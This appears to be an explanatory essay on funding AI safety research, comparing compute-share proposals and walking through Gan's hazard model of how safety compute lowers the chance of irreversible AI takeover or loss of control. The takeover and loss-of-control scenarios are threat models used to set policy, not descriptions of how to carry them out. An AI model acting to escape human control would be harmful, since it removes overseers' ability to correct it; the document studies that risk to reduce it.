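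A compromise is to agree now on what would trigger a shift of resources later. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes that policymakers identify which kinds of automated AI research would pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. Once companies crossed a threshold, incentives would push them to move computing power and staff into safety research or into spreading existing AI more widely. People who doubt that AI will soon automate research could accept this rule without expecting it to take effect. It would still leave little time to train the people who would use the added resources.

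### How large a share?

Under the logarithmic rule, each doubling of a field is worth as much as the last one and costs twice as much. The rule sets no size at which a field is big enough, so people who want a target for safety have usually proposed a share of the total.

Bengio and colleagues called on large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety in the broad sense, including ethical use. They described a third as comparable to spending on capabilities, though capabilities would get twice as much as safety if the rest of the budget went to them. They didn't base the fraction on an estimate of what the work would cost, so it is best read as a judgement that safety should be one of a developer's main activities.

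*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) reports Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research compute went to safety during one week of 2026. The estimate relied on best-effort labels, and one week may not be typical. If it is, safety received roughly $360 million of the $5.93 billion or more that Anthropic spent in half a year on computing for research and its own use. Raising safety's share to a third would take about $2 billion, a 5.5-fold increase, or two and a half doublings. On the logarithmic rule, that increase would produce about as much extra progress as the rise from 1 percent to 6 percent did, at more than five times the cost.

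The AI Futures Project wrote its proposal after more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to help build the tools for pacing AI development. Its main compute rule would require each developer to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, leaving at most 5 percent for everything else. The group suggests starting the safety minimum at about 5 percent, so that companies would do no great harm if they spent all of it on capabilities, and raising it once the rule works. It recommends pilots of 5 to 20 percent now.

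The rule would make companies publish the results of this research and most of the code, to avoid arguments about what counts as safety. A company that used the compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with every competitor. But researchers might avoid experimenting on the company's most advanced systems for fear of revealing how they work, which would make the safety research less useful. Companies could ask outside auditors to let them withhold particular details.

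The 25 percent is a share of all compute, while the third that Bengio and colleagues proposed is a share of the research budget. Under the 70-25-5 split, safety would get 25 of the 30 units that don't go to customers, or 83 percent of research compute. Serving customers, including free users, took at most 34 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, so the company would also have to at least double that share. This is a proposal to slow AI development sharply as well as to fund safety.

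The AI Futures Project thinks fixed shares have a serious flaw. Most of the extra time they provide comes while models are still fairly weak, but the group cares most about slowing down near the end, when mistakes are more dangerous and smarter models could help with alignment. It would prefer to limit each company's risk, as estimated by independent assessors. In its example, development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible AI takeover, and good regulation cuts this to about 40 percent. Splitting that risk among three companies would allow each about 1 percent per month. The group admits that this is enormously high by aviation standards, and that companies would press the assessors to call their models safe.

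### Gan's model of safety compute

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, used those example figures to ask where extra safety compute should come from. Gan models a single developer whose AI can already automate coding. At full speed, the developer reaches AI that outperforms the best human experts in 18 months. The developer gives 50 percent of its compute to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and it has a 75 percent chance of permanently losing control of AI over the 18 months.

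The model treats the danger as a hazard, a chance of catastrophe in each month that no catastrophe has happened yet. Adding the hazard up over the whole period gives a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces the hazard in every later month. At the starting share of 5 percent, a month of work lowers all later danger by about 8 percent, so eight months of it cut the danger in half. Extra compute speeds up this learning, but with diminishing returns. If s is safety's share of compute, the speed is

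y = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute because it comes from the developer's deployed models. Doubling safety's share of compute from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

Gan then lets a regulator take compute from customers, as long as they lose no more than 11.5 percent of the service they would have received over the 18 months. With a constant share, safety can get about 15 percent of compute instead of 5, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 58 percent. If safety instead starts with more than a third of all compute and gradually drops back to 5 percent, the chance falls to 51 percent for the same loss of service. Safety knowledge gained early protects more of the period that follows, and customers lose less service when compute is taken early because both the chips and the models are still relatively poor.

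When Gan starts from a 25 percent chance of catastrophe, the same plan cuts it to 14 percent. H falls from 0.29 to 0.15, a cut of about 49 percent, which is nearly the same as the cut from 1.39 to 0.71 when the starting risk is 75 percent. At starting risks of 10 and 5 percent, the plan also removes about half of the danger. Someone who thinks the AI Futures Project is far too gloomy can therefore accept the proportional result, though halving a 5 percent risk justifies less sacrifice than halving a 75 percent one.

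Larger sacrifices reduce the risk further, but with diminishing returns. In the last column below, the regulator may also slow capability research, and customers receive the compute that this research no longer needs once development is complete.

| Service that customers give up | Catastrophe risk if only customers pay | Risk if capability research may pay too |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
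| 11.5% | 51% | 51% |
| 34.5% | 36% | 34% |
| 69.1% | 30% | 21% |

Every row gives a higher risk than any airline or nuclear regulator would accept, so in this model even a very large share for safety isn't enough.

### Which assumptions drive the result

The most important assumption is that safety research works well. Gan chose its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk from 75 to 40 percent. The AI Futures Project had offered those numbers only as an example, and its 40 percent described a system of risk limits, not a pause. By a rough calculation, a constant safety share of about 15 percent makes learning about 36 percent faster, and by month 18 the extra knowledge cuts the remaining hazard by about 43 percent. If safety research were a tenth as productive, the cut would be about 5 percent. In the companion paper *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*,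 Gan (2026) also names the productivity of safety research as the unknown on which promises about pacing depend.

The advice to spend early also assumes that safety research stays equally productive throughout, while capability research becomes ten times as fast in the model because better AI helps with it. Safety's share could rise over time, rather than fall, only if safety research became more than about three times as productive over the 18 months. If AI speeds up safety research as much as capability research, Gan's advice might reverse, and the AI Futures Project would be right to want more time near the end. This is much the same disagreement as the one over whether AI will do the research itself.

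Gan also assumes that the danger ends once AI surpasses the best experts, for instance because AI that is still under control helps to align its successors. The result gets much worse without this assumption. In one test where the danger continues, a constant rule with the same 11.5 percent limit leaves the chance of catastrophe at 99 percent. The model includes only one developer and represents its rivals with a limit on delays, so it doesn't show whether a competitor would take advantage of the slowdown.

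The case for taking extra safety compute from customers is weaker than the headline numbers suggest. Gan finds that this costs less than slowing capability research when the developer can quickly give customers the chips that research frees up at the end. But if capability research uses more than about 64 percent of compute, slowing it a little costs less. At least 73 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to things other than paying customers, and Gan concludes from this that extra safety compute should come from capability research. However, the 73 percent includes free users and internal work, so the research share could still be below 64 percent.

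Someone would also have to measure any minimum share. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, commits them to monitoring their models and to independent audits, but Gan notes that it does not set an amount of compute for safety. Anthropic runs its compute as a single pool, so an auditor enforcing a 25 percent minimum there would first have to get the company to label its experiments every week, as it did for the 6 percent estimate.
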